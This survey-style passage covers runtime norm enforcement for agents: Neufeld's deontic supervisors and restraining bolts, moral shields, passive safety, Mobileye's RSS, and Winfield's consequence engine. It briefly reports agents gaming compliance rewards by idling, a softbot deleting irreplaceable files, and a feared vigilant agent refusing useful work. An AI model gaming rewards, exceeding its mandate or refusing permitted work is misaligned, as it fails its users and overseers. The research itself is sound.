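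A shield computed in advance from a map would have found that earlier turn. The supervisor has no model of its surroundings, so its designers have dealt with the problem in two other ways. They have written extra norms against entering dangerous places, which kept vegetarian Pac-Man away from dead ends when a ghost was near, but this requires somebody to foresee every trap. They have also let the agent learn about the norms itself.

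In the second approach, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, the supervisor acts as a teacher during training. It gives the agent a second reward, separate from the points in the game:

- R<sub>N</sub>(s, a) = −1 if the prover derives that action a is forbidden in state s
- R<sub>N</sub>(s, a) = 0 otherwise.

The agent learns to predict both totals. In each state it first finds the actions with the best expected total of R<sub>N</sub>, then picks from these the one that should earn the most points. Because the agent never adds the two rewards together, no amount of points can outweigh a violation. The size of the penalty therefore doesn't matter, since doubling it would double every policy's total of R<sub>N</sub> and the same policies would still be best.

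Neufeld tested this on a tiny version of the game, with one ghost and 11 pellets, over 1,000 games:

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Points and norms | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Points only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0.000 |
| Points and norms | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

In this cramped maze, the supervisor alone prevented every violation but made the agent play very badly. Training on the norms improved its play, but it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Combining the two gave the best results on every measure except violations, because Pac-Man ate one ghost, again by accident at the power pellet. This is good evidence for using both, although it comes from one small game and one simple prohibition.

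The strict ordering of the two rewards failed in the full-sized maze, where the agent could only approximate its predictions. The agent stayed at its starting point for the whole game because it ran no risk of breaking a norm there. Neufeld got better results in this maze with a weighted sum of the two rewards, but that brings back the problem of choosing the weights.

### Counting violations

An agent that receives the same penalty for every forbidden action has no reason to prefer a lesser evil. In 2024, Neufeld demonstrated this with a game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them to a market. Bandits attack in certain areas, and the merchant can either fight or hand over the goods, which counts as negotiating. A pacifist rule set forbids the merchant to enter a dangerous area and adds a contrary-to-duty obligation to negotiate if attacked there.

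The only way to the market leads through one dangerous area, so the merchant has to break the first rule. The agent trained with the 2022 method correctly avoided a second area that it didn't need to cross, but when the bandits attacked, it fought. Fighting and negotiating both happened in a forbidden area, so both received a penalty of −1, and fighting let the merchant keep the goods.

Neufeld's remedy is to count. A violation occurs whenever the prover can derive that something is obligatory but can't derive that it is the case. The agent now chooses in three stages:

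1. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations over the whole journey. Each step on which the agent breaks any norm counts once, and later steps count for less.
2. From these, it keeps the actions that break the fewest norms right now.
3. From these, it picks the one that earns the most.

Fighting breaks two norms, because the merchant is in a forbidden area and isn't negotiating. Handing over the goods breaks only one, so the merchant hands them over.

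The order of the stages matters. On a second map, the merchant could either enter a dangerous area or avoid it by a path that later led through two others, and it chose to enter. A supervisor that only filtered moves would have made the merchant take the other path, which was lawful at the time, and would then have had to let it break the rule twice. Neufeld's method is designed to let an agent break a norm now so as to break it less often later. Whether an agent may do this is a moral question, and someone who thinks that each violation is wrong in itself might prefer the filter.

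The theorem prover also slows training, since it runs at every step. Neufeld therefore has the supervisor calculate beforehand how many violations each action would cause under each combination of the facts that the norms mention. This took about half a second for the merchant and reduced training time by more than 99 percent. Like a shield, the table is ready before the agent starts, but it still contains no information about what will happen next. The number of combinations also becomes very large if the norms mention many facts.

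### Penalizing breaches over time

Defeasible deontic logic has no notion of time, so it can't express a duty to do something before a deadline. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) returns to temporal logic to include such duties. It adapts the restraining bolt, a technique named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.

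The original restraining bolt translates each rule into an automaton and adds the automaton's state to what the agent observes. The agent can then learn to base its actions on its history, such as whether a deadline is running. It earns an extra reward whenever it satisfies a rule.

Rewarding an agent for compliance at every step works badly for norms with conditions. The agent satisfies "If you are at a tree, do not take wood" at every step it spends away from trees, so it can collect rewards by wasting time. Neufeld and colleagues calculate the effect for a merchant who may take ore but not wood, and who earns 50 points for each item gathered and 100 for each item sold, with a discount factor of 0.9. The reward for compliance has to exceed 103 points per step to make obeying the norm more profitable than taking the wood. But if it exceeds 60, the merchant does better by staying in a dangerous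 area and repeatedly failing to escape than by going to market, so no reward makes the merchant both obey the norm and go to market.

The normative restraining bolt gives no reward for compliance and a penalty for each violation, so an agent gains nothing by delaying when no norm applies to it. The temporal logic can express two kinds of duty that the supervisor could not: keeping something true until a deadline, and making something true at least once before a deadline. The rules can also include exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations.

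A restraining bolt shapes what the agent learns but doesn't block actions at runtime. Its penalties count toward the same total as the agent's other rewards, so a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty for a breach. A designer who wants both deadlines and a firm veto would have to combine the bolt with something that checks actions as they occur.

### Ranking reasons at the bridge

Counting violations would not settle the hardest case at the bridge, where someone is drowning and the robot can reach him only by pushing another person into the water. Suppose a supervisor enforced one norm against pushing people and another requiring rescue. Either choice would break one norm, so the count would be tied and the robot's policy would decide, perhaps according to which option delivered the parcel sooner. Neufeld acknowledges the general problem. Priorities in defeasible deontic logic decide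 between rules that contradict each other directly, but these two conflict only because of where people are standing. Neufeld suggests giving violations different weights.

The moral shield that Baum and colleagues proposed in 2024 deals with such cases by ranking the reasons behind the duties. They took their logic from the philosopher John Horty, who argues in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) that a reason is a fact that supports an action through a default rule. For example, the fact that someone is in the water is a reason to rescue them under the default rule "if someone is in the water, rescue them".

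Horty's theory consists of a set of default rules, a ranking of the rules and the facts of the situation. It determines which rules are binding, meaning that the agent ought to follow them. A rule is binding if it meets three conditions:

- Its premise is true, in which case Horty calls the rule triggered.
- Its conclusion is compatible with the facts and with the other rules the agent is following.
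- No higher-ranked triggered rule has a conclusion that rules it out. If one does, the rule is defeated.

Since the second condition refers to the other rules the agent follows, the rules have to be evaluated together. The theory requires a set that contains exactly the rules that are binding for someone who follows that set. The conclusions of those rules are the agent's obligations. The moral shield blocks every action that does not conform to them, and the agent pursues its task with the remaining actions.

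The example theory for the bridge has two rules:

- W: if someone is on the bridge, wait.
- R: if someone is in the water, rescue them.

R ranks above W. The outcome in each situation follows from the definitions:

| On the bridge | In the water | Triggered | Binding | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | Neither rule | Neither rule | It delivers the package, and the shield blocks nothing |
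| Nobody | Someone | R | R | It leaves the delivery and goes to the rescue |
| Someone | Nobody | W | W | It stays off the occupied field until the bridge is clear |
| Someone | Someone | Both rules | R | It goes to the rescue, even if it pushes the other person in |

In the last row, the robot cannot both wait and carry out the rescue. R ranks above W, so R defeats W and the duty to wait disappears. With the opposite ranking, the robot would stand still while the swimmer drowned. Like the ceilings on harm in Dargasz's constraints, the ranking doesn't follow from the mathematics.

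The last row also depends on how the designer describes the facts. When the robot can reach the swimmer without crossing the occupied field, both rules should bind. They will if the facts include a conflict between waiting and rescuing only when the robot's path is blocked. If the designer instead declared the two actions always incompatible, the duty to wait would be cancelled whenever anyone fell in, and the robot would be free to push people even when it had no need to.

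### Learning from a moral judge

A programmer gives Neufeld's supervisor its norms. Baum and colleagues want the robot to learn its reasons from a moral judge, a person or system that watches the robot and corrects it. When the robot does something wrong, the judge states what the robot should have done and which fact was the reason. The robot then adds the matching default rule if it doesn't have one, or moves the existing rule up the ranking if another rule had overridden it.

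Suppose the robot starts without any rules and pushes someone off the bridge. The judge tells it that it should have waited because someone was on the bridge, and the robot adds W. Later it delivers its package while someone drowns. The judge corrects it again, and it adds R. It now has both rules but no ranking between them. When someone is in the water and someone else is blocking the bridge, Horty's theory allows two sets of binding rules, one with W and one with R. If the robot waits and the judge objects that it should have gone to the rescue, the robot ranks R above W.

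This method is easier for the judge than writing a complete moral code, since people can often say what was wrong with a particular action more readily than they can state general principles. Anyone can also inspect the rules and find out which reason took priority. But the robot learns only from mistakes that the judge sees, and some of those mistakes would be fatal outside a simulation. It also cannot tell a wise correction from a prejudiced one, so the learned reasons that justify its actions may be wrong.

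In Dargasz's simulation of the bridge, the robot learns its rules from case-by-case feedback and uses them to decide when to interrupt its delivery. The experiments, which Dargasz calls initial, show that the learned reasons, the shield and the reinforcement learner can work together when only two facts matter morally and the simulation provides both correctly. They don't test whether a judge could teach a robot hundreds of rules without introducing contradictions.

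The 2026 successor, GRACE, extends the approach to other kinds of agent, including language models. A moral module determines which general kinds of action, such as "wait" or "rescue", are permissible. A decision-making module contains the original agent, which chooses the specific steps. A guard monitors those steps and enforces the moral module's verdict. The paper's example is a therapy assistant based on a language model. The rules can be inspected here too, but someone has to determine whether a given sentence to a patient counts as a kind of action the rules forbid, which is much harder than determining whether a robot has entered an occupied field.

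## Robots that answer only for their own part and robots that step in

A runtime block can stop a machine from causing harm, but people are also harmed by others or by their own mistakes. A driver may swerve into a self-driving car, or a pedestrian may walk toward a hole that a robot has detected. Some designers build blocks that prevent only collisions for which the machine would be responsible. Others want the machine to step in to protect people, even if it has to leave its task or put itself at risk.

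### Standing still before a collision

No robot can guarantee that it will avoid every collision, because someone could run into it while it is parked in a corner. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore ask which collisions would be the robot's fault and prove that it can avoid those. One standard for moving obstacles, such as people and vehicles, is passive safety, which requires the robot to be already standing still if a collision happens.

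Suppose a robot moving at speed v can brake at a rate of at least b, and nothing around it moves faster than V. The robot needs v/b seconds to stop. In that time it covers v²/(2b), and an obstacle coming straight at it covers V × v/b. While the robot is moving, it must therefore keep

distance > v²/(2b) + V × v/b

from every obstacle. It needs more room than this before it may accelerate. Up to ε seconds can pass before its next decision, and it might spend all of that time speeding up at its maximum rate, A, while the obstacle keeps coming. This adds

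(A/b + 1) × (Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

Mitsch and colleagues describe a controller that may brake at any time but may accelerate only if its distance from every obstacle exceeds the sum of both expressions. In effect, this condition blocks unsafe acceleration at runtime, with braking as the null response. They note that other navigation programs could rely on the same condition if a monitor checked the programs' decisions while the robot was running.

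Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 meters per second, brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Nearby cyclists ride at up to 5 meters per second. The robot needs 1 meter to stop, and a cyclist could come 5 meters closer while it brakes. The 0.1-second gap between decisions adds 1.4 meters, so the robot may accelerate only if every cyclist is more than 7.4 meters away.

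Passive safety requires very little knowledge of other people. The robot doesn't have to predict where a cyclist is going or assume that the cyclist is paying attention, because the proof covers every movement the cyclist could make up to the top speed. If everything that moved were passively safe, there would be no collisions. A careless cyclist can still hit the robot, but the robot's own speed adds nothing to the impact.

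### Leaving others room to brake

Mitsch and colleagues also criticize this standard because a passively safe robot can "go kamikaze" by stopping where others can't avoid it. Suppose the cyclist is traveling at 5 meters per second, takes 1 second to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s². The cyclist then covers 5 meters before braking and another 5 before stopping. If the robot pulls out and stops 3 meters in front of the bicycle, its null response causes an unavoidable collision, yet the robot has kept to the rule.

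Passive friendly safety, which Mitsch and colleagues take from earlier work by Maček and colleagues, closes this gap. When the robot stops, it must leave others enough room to stop as well. If τ is the longest time they take to react and b<sub>o</sub> the weakest braking they are capable of, the robot has to keep an additional distance of

V²/(2b<sub>o</sub>) + τV.

For the cyclist, this comes to 10 meters, so the robot may now accelerate only if the cyclist is more than 17.4 meters away. Under that limit, it would have waited instead of pulling out.

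A friendly robot has to know more about other people than a passively safe one. Its guarantee fails if it is wrong about them, for example when a cyclist looks at a phone for two seconds and reacts later than the robot assumed. Mitsch and colleagues still count the robot as safe if the cyclist has room to brake and chooses not to, because the cyclist is then to blame.

Some robots can't detect what is behind them. Those that can would have to stop whenever something came close from behind, although driving away might be safer. Mitsch and colleagues therefore propose passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible for collisions in front and at its sides as long as it stays within the area it can observe. Anyone who hits it from behind is responsible for that collision, as in a similar convention among drivers.

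### A following distance for cars

Plain passive safety would not work on a highway. If other cars are moving at up to 20 meters per second, a car that travels at that speed and brakes at 4 m/s² would have to keep more than 150 meters from all of them, including the ones in the next lane.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed a rule for self-driving cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot ensure that none of them will hit it, and that it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. Their goal is a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

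They also wanted a standard that engineers could prove a car meets. Road testing would take too long. Engineers would have to drive a car about 30 billion miles to show that it has no more than one fatal accident per billion hours, and they would have to start again after any change to the software.

RSS interprets the duty of care, a legal principle that requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It turns five rules into mathematics:

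- Do not run into the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way if others fail to give it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate how much room a car needs if the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The rear car has speed v<sub>r</sub> and the front car v<sub>f</sub>. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a rate a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at only b<sub>min</sub>, the weakest braking that the rule accepts. The front car brakes at b<sub>max</sub>, the strongest braking that the rear car has to expect. The safe distance is

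d = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + aρ²/2 + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)²/(2b<sub>min</sub>) − v<sub>f</sub>²/(2b<sub>max</sub>),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b<sub>min</sub> is 4 m/s² and b<sub>max</sub> is 8 m/s²:

1. During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 meters and reaches 22 meters per second.
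2. It then needs 22² ÷ 8 = 60.5 meters to stop.
3. The front car stops after 20² ÷ 16 = 25 meters.
4. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 meters.

If the gap shrinks below this distance, the situation counts as dangerous. After the response time, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops, it may not start again until the gap is safe. A car that follows these rules never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than 8 m/s². In the proof, every dangerous period begins with a gap that is just large enough, so the required braking either restores a safe gap or stops the car in time. The same argument then applies to the next dangerous period.

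The safe distance depends heavily on what the rear car assumes about the front car. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops after 20 meters, and the safe distance rises to 61.5 meters. If the rear car made no assumption, it would have to treat the front car as already stationary and keep 81.5 meters away. A faster response helps more, and with a response time of half a second, 40.4 meters would be enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these numbers, because they determine what each driver may expect of the others.

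RSS treats sideways movement in a similar way. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the gap that became unsafe last determines what they must do. If a car drifts over from the next lane, the sideways gap became unsafe last, so both cars have to stop moving toward each other. A car holding its lane already meets this requirement, so the drifting car, which doesn't, is responsible if they collide.

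### If everyone complies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all cars on a multi-lane road respond properly, none will collide. They call this "utopia" and claim it extends to junctions, pedestrians and places with limited visibility. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof that cars following the rule on distance don't collide. With human drivers on the road, RSS guarantees much less, because a car that follows it can still be in an accident that is someone else's fault.

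Limiting what each car is responsible for also makes RSS practical to compute. A car works out what it has to do about each nearby car separately, then obeys the strictest result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a small duty to help others would make this method fail. Suppose a car had to speed up a little whenever someone approached fast from behind. If the car ahead braked at the same moment, the car in the middle would have to speed up and slow down at once. To resolve such conflicts, it would have to consider all the surrounding cars together, which takes much more computation and a different kind of proof. This is a strong argument for making each machine answer only for its own part, because rules can't protect people if machines can't follow them.

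### When another driver makes a mistake

RSS does include a limited duty to make up for other people's mistakes. It applies when another car has failed to respond properly and a collision may follow. The car then has to look for an evasive maneuver:

1. It predicts the other car's path by assuming that it will keep accelerating or braking as it is now.
2. It looks for a maneuver that would avoid the collision and end the danger within a set time.
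3. It rules out any maneuver that would violate its basic duties to the other cars around it, or that would need more braking or acceleration than RSS permits.
4. If a maneuver remains, the car has to carry it out.

Suppose a car on the right keeps drifting towards a self-driving car. The self-driving car may have to brake or move left, although it has done nothing wrong. It must not move left if another car is too close on that side, and it must not brake harder than the driver behind has to expect. These limits keep it from passing the danger on to someone else, and the proof for a world in which everyone complies still holds.

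The definition covers only accidents in which the car would be involved. If a truck is rolling toward a pedestrian and the self-driving car could stop it by driving into its path, RSS does not require the car to do so. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as obliging cars to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively, and adds that each society decides where to draw the line between the two. Being at fault in this sense may differ from doing harm in the moral sense.

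### Use in standards

RSS has influenced IEEE 2846, an engineering standard on the assumptions that automated vehicles make about other road users. According to IEEE (2021), the standard's working group reviewed RSS alongside other formal models. Until 2022 the group's chair was Jack Weast of Intel, which owned Mobileye. IEEE (2022) then named Francesca Favaro of Waymo, a Mobileye competitor, as acting chair.

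For a set of driving scenarios, the 2022 standard lists the foreseeable behavior that a safety model has to take into account, such as how fast others may be going, how hard they can brake and how quickly they respond. RSS needs this kind of information, but the standard doesn't prescribe RSS. A companion guide from April 2025, IEEE 3321, explains to manufacturers how to apply the standard, including how to find suitable values for the assumptions. According to IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* page, following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The latest amendment, which IEEE (2026) reported in May, adds scenarios and types of road user.

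Mobileye has also adapted the rule to cars with human drivers. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes a driver-assistance system that brakes early to keep a safe distance. Its guarantees, too, hold only if everyone complies.

### Asimov's inaction clause

The opposite rule is best known from science fiction. In a 1942 story, Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. The first forbids a robot to hurt people, and its inaction clause also forbids the robot to stand by while they get hurt. The second requires robots to obey people and the third requires them to protect themselves, but both give way to the first. A robot that stands still while someone drowns therefore breaks the first law.

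Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn the first law into something software could follow. They were thinking of construction robots and also of "softbots", programs that carry out tasks on a computer. One of their softbots has to free up disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed two kinds of constraint for the program's planner:

- **dont-disturb** names a condition that the agent may never make false, even temporarily. It overrides the user's orders.
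- **restore** names a condition that the agent may make false while it works but should put right before it finishes. The user's orders override it.

Suppose a dont-disturb constraint protects files that have no backup, and a step in the plan would delete a paper that has none. The planner checks every effect of the deletion against the constraint and finds a violation. It can still delete the paper after copying it to tape. Otherwise, it has to find another way to free up space or refuse the order.

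Both constraints apply only to the agent's own conduct. The agent doesn't have to protect a private file that was already readable by everyone when the agent started, and it doesn't have to clean up after others. Weld and Etzioni also assume that only the agent's actions change anything, so nobody else can cause harm. They could therefore formalize the ban on injuring people without formalizing the inaction clause.

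They do sketch how to add "vigilance", which means preventing people from harming themselves. Computers already show a little vigilance when they ask users to confirm deleting all their files. A designer could attach a name to each constraint. A constraint marked "self" would cover only the agent, one marked "Sam" would make the agent try to stop Sam from violating it, and one marked "everyone" would make it try to stop all agents from doing so.

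Weld and Etzioni expect three problems with this extension. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy up while they are still working or undo something they wanted. People would probably find the agent extremely annoying. And an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. The last problem is the most serious because a duty to prevent harm, unlike a ban on causing it, may never leave the agent free to do anything else.

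### The consequence engine

Twenty years later, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that follows a simple version of the inaction clause. They gave it a consequence engine, which simulates the robot and its surroundings to predict the result of each action the robot could take. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and intervenes in the robot's choice of action.

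They explain the idea with a robot, a person and a hole in the ground. The person is walking toward the hole. The engine simulates four actions and rates the danger to the robot and to the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls into the hole |
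| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls into the hole |

The engine then applies a rule:

- If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, permit the actions that are safe for the robot.
- Otherwise, permit only the action or actions that are least dangerous for the person.

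Here the person's danger depends on what the robot does, so the engine permits only "ahead right". The robot risks damage and bumps into the person to keep them from falling.

This case is the best argument for a duty to step in. A passively safe robot could stand still and let the person fall without breaking its own rule. It would probably have to, because passive safety forbids it to be moving when it makes contact. The consequence engine instead causes a minor collision to prevent a fatal fall.

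On the robotics website Robohub, Winfield compares the engine to a governor and says it tells the robot "what not to do". But if the engine rules out three of four possible actions, it in effect requires the fourth, as a shield can.

The rule is also extreme, because any difference in danger to the person, however small, outweighs any danger to the robot. If one action had a danger rating of 3 for the person and 10 for the robot, and another had ratings of 4 and 0, the robot would destroy itself to lower the person's danger by one point. That may be acceptable for a cheap machine, but not if its loss would endanger other people.

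### Trials with one and two people in danger

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, with other e-pucks in place of people. Robot A had the engine. Robot H could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 centimeters wide in the middle of an arena. A camera system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulations. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 actions, each 10 seconds into the future, on the assumption that H would keep moving in a straight line.

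The experimental engine scored each point that A could move to by how close it was to A's destination, rather than applying the simple rule directly. When the simulation showed that H was in danger, the engine added a stronger score for points near H. This second score drew A toward H, so the engine now did more than veto actions.

In the first trial, A was alone and always drove around the hole. In the second, H headed straight for the hole. A set off toward its destination, but changed course once the engine predicted that H would fall in. When A got in the way, H's own collision avoidance made H turn aside, and A carried on to its destination. This worked in every run. Winfield (2025) still shows a film of the experiment in talks and points out the moment when A changes course, because the first law takes effect then.

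The rescue depended on H behaving predictably and steering away from A. A person might walk around the robot and fall in anyway, or trip over it. The trial shows that a simple robot can predict an accident and act in time, but only when it knows in advance where the danger is and what the other party will do.

In the third trial, two robots headed for the hole from the same distance. In one run, A tried to reach both, got to neither in time and then turned back toward its destination. Over all 33 runs, A saved at least one robot in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

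A dithered because nothing in the engine favored either robot. The engine also started each calculation afresh, so nothing committed A to a rescue it had begun. When A did save one, it was largely by chance. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first. After that rescue, A could sometimes reach the other as well.

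Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing which of the two people to save. They argue that such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineers' convenience. That is reasonable if one of the people is a child or is easier to reach. But if both are in equal danger, even an arbitrary choice is better than letting both fall.

### Later versions

Later robots still simulated consequences but found and compared actions differently. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a version for small humanoid NAO robots. Its engine evaluated only a sample of the possible actions, whereas the e-puck's had evaluated every point on a grid. Sampling takes less computation, but the robot can save the person only if the sample includes an action that would do so.

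Another version replaced the e-puck's weighted scores with explicit logic, which compares outcomes by how severe they are and whether a person or a robot would suffer them. As *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes, this let its developers check the decisions with a formal method called model checking. The moral priorities are also easier to find in explicit logic than in a set of weights.

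Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer on top of an ordinary robot controller and want this layer to be both proactive and open to inspection. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) explains how such a design handles a rescue. If a simulator predicts that a person will reach a dangerous place, a planner proposes points where the robot could intercept them. The simulator then predicts the outcome of each proposal, and a governor ranks the proposals by Asimov's laws.

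A veto alone could not bring about the rescue, so the planner supplies it. But the dilemma from the third trial remains, because Asimov's laws do not rank one endangered person above another. If two rescues have equally good predicted outcomes, the governor needs another rule to choose between them.

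## Whether vetoing actions matches the line between doing and allowing

A runtime block that only vetoes can stop a robot from pushing someone into the water, but it can't make the robot pull anyone out. This resembles the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, the moral view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. A component that only refuses harmful commands satisfies the doctrine in simple cases, but it fails when the machine is already moving or holding someone up, or when the rules describe outcomes instead of actions.

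### The case for a match

*Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of Woollard's book, illustrates the doctrine with a drowning child. A person may let the child drown if a rescue would kill the rescuer, but may not push the child into a pond, even if that is the only way to save their own life. A block that vetoes pushing a child in but does not require a rescue would draw the line in the same place.

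The resemblance extends to other people's wrongs. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, contrasts a rule against killing innocent people with a rule to minimize such killings. Buckland (2021), in *Agent-Relativity and the Status of Deontological Restrictions*, discusses a way to show the difference in logical form:

- For every agent x, x must act such that [x does not kill innocent people].
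- For every agent x, x must bring it about, as far as x can, that [there is minimal killing of innocent people].

The ban on killing has an x inside the brackets, so it gives each agent a different aim, to avoid killings by that agent. The rule to minimize killings has no x there, so it gives everyone the same aim.

A block with a rule against pushing works like an agent-relative constraint, which forbids an agent from breaking a rule even to prevent more breaches by others. The block checks only the robot's own proposed action, so it would stop the robot from pushing one person even to prevent two vandals from each pushing someone else.

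A rule can name the robot without being agent-relative. Buckland points out that "x must act such that x minimizes murders" mentions x in what it requires x to do, but demands exactly the same conduct as the rule to minimize murders. Similarly, "the robot must ensure that nobody drowns" mentions the robot without limiting the rule to what the robot does.

### Four accounts of doing harm

To compare a block with the doctrine in harder cases, a designer needs to know what counts as doing harm. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several accounts.

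Philippa Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by the agent's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Agents do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence or if they remove an obstacle that would have stopped it. For Foot, this is not the same as the distinction between action and inaction. For example, an actor who stays at home on the night of a play spoils the performance by doing nothing.

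On Warren Quinn's account, agents do harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allow harm if it is an inaction. Woollard applies this in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* to a rescue worker who drives two injured men to the hospital and passes a third man in the path of a boulder. The worker is acting, but the driving contributes to the third man's death only by explaining why nobody stopped to free him. The worker's most direct contribution is the failure to stop, so the worker allows the death.

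Quinn counts some inactions as doing harm rather than allowing it. Suppose a passenger could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the tracks, but lets it run in order to reach a destination. Quinn holds that the passenger kills, because the train is acting as the passenger's agent. If the passenger had some other reason for not stopping the train, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, Quinn would not call the inaction killing.

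Jonathan Bennett counts the ways an agent could have behaved. If most of them would have avoided the harm, the agent's relevance to it is "positive", which roughly corresponds to doing. If most would have led to the harm, it is "negative". Someone who pours salt on a slug is positively relevant to its death, because almost anything else they could have done would have spared it. Someone who fails to move a slug out of the path of a car is negatively relevant.

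Woollard's account develops Foot's. Agents do harm if a complete sequence of "substantial" facts connects their behavior to the victim, as when someone pushes a boulder that rolls downhill and hits a person. The fact that nobody stopped the boulder is normally only a condition for the harm. But the absence of a barrier can be part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim.

Bennett's account is easy to apply to the robot at the bridge, which has six actions. If someone is standing in the field to the south, five of the six avoid pushing that person, so pushing counts as positive. If a swimmer next to the robot is about to drown, five of the six let him drown, so failing to save him counts as negative. These are the expected answers, but they depend on the designer's list of actions. If the designer gave the robot ten ways to pull a person out, most of its actions would save the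 swimmer, so failing to save him would count as positive. It is hard to believe that this change to the software would turn letting someone die into something like killing.

### Five cases at the bridge

Five cases show where the designs agree with the doctrine:

- **Push:** someone is standing on the bridge, and the robot proposes to move into the same field.
- **Fall:** someone has slipped into the water, and the robot could pull them out but stays idle.
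- **Dilemma:** someone is drowning, and the robot can reach them only by pushing another person off the bridge.
- **Rolling:** the robot is already rolling toward a person and issues no command to brake.
- **Rope:** the robot is holding a rope from which someone hangs above the water, and it proposes to let go.

No developer tested these designs on all five cases, so the table applies each design's rules to the cases. It assumes that anyone the robot pushes or drops will drown before the robot can reach them. The governor has rules against pushing and dropping people. The shield's specification is that nobody may drown or be in a collision with the robot. The moral shield has its two example rules, with rescue ranked above waiting. The fault-only rule is passive safety, which requires the robot to be standing still if a collision happens.

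| | Push | Fall | Dilemma | Rolling | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification under the doctrine | Doing | Allowing | Crossing does harm, waiting allows it | Doing, on most accounts | Depends on whose rope it is |
| Ethical governor | Blocks it | Permits it | Blocks crossing | Permits it | Blocks it |
| Shield over states | Blocks it | Blocks it | Has no action to permit | Blocks it | Blocks it |
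| Moral shield | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks waiting | Permits it | Permits it |
| Fault-only rule | Blocks it | Permits it | Blocks crossing | Blocks it | Permits it |
| Consequence engine | Blocks it | Blocks it | Has no rule for choosing | Blocks it | Blocks it |

All five designs block the push. The fault-only rule comes closest to the doctrine overall, although it covers only collisions, not ropes.

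A designer can accept the doctrine of doing and allowing and still block idling after the fall, because letting someone drown for the sake of a parcel may be indefensible even if pushing them in would be harder still to justify. Some designs conflict with the doctrine because they derive this duty to rescue by treating the drowning in the same way as a push.

### Rules about outcomes

Knoks and Slavkovik argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that any sensible description of a moral choice needs a standard that applies either to the agent's actions or to the states of affairs it can bring about. "The robot does not push anyone" is a standard for actions, while "Nobody drowns" is a standard for states of affairs, under which a drowning counts the same whether the robot pushed the person or the person slipped.

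This explains why the shield and the consequence engine both require the rescue. In the dilemma, neither gives the robot a reason to prefer waiting. One person drowns whatever the robot does, so both choices break the shield's specification, and the engine has no rule for choosing between two people.

A standard for outcomes can also be too lenient. Suppose the robot could always pull the person out in time after pushing them in. If the specification covered only drownings, a shield with minimal interference would have to permit the push, because the robot could still prevent a drowning. According to the doctrine, the push would still count as doing harm, because the person would end up cold, wet and frightened.

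The designer can correct both problems by recording in the model who caused each fall and forbidding states in which the robot has pushed someone. Shields can then enforce the doctrine's ban on doing harm, but the designer has to decide what counts as causing a fall.

### Harm without a command

The governor has the opposite flaw, because it counts only issuing a command as doing something. When the robot is rolling toward a person, there is no proposed push for the governor to check, so it lets the robot stay idle. The moral shield fails here for a related reason. In the example from Baum and colleagues, "wait" covers every action, including staying idle, except stepping onto the occupied bridge. An idle robot stays where it is on their grid, but a real robot traveling at 2 meters per second keeps moving.

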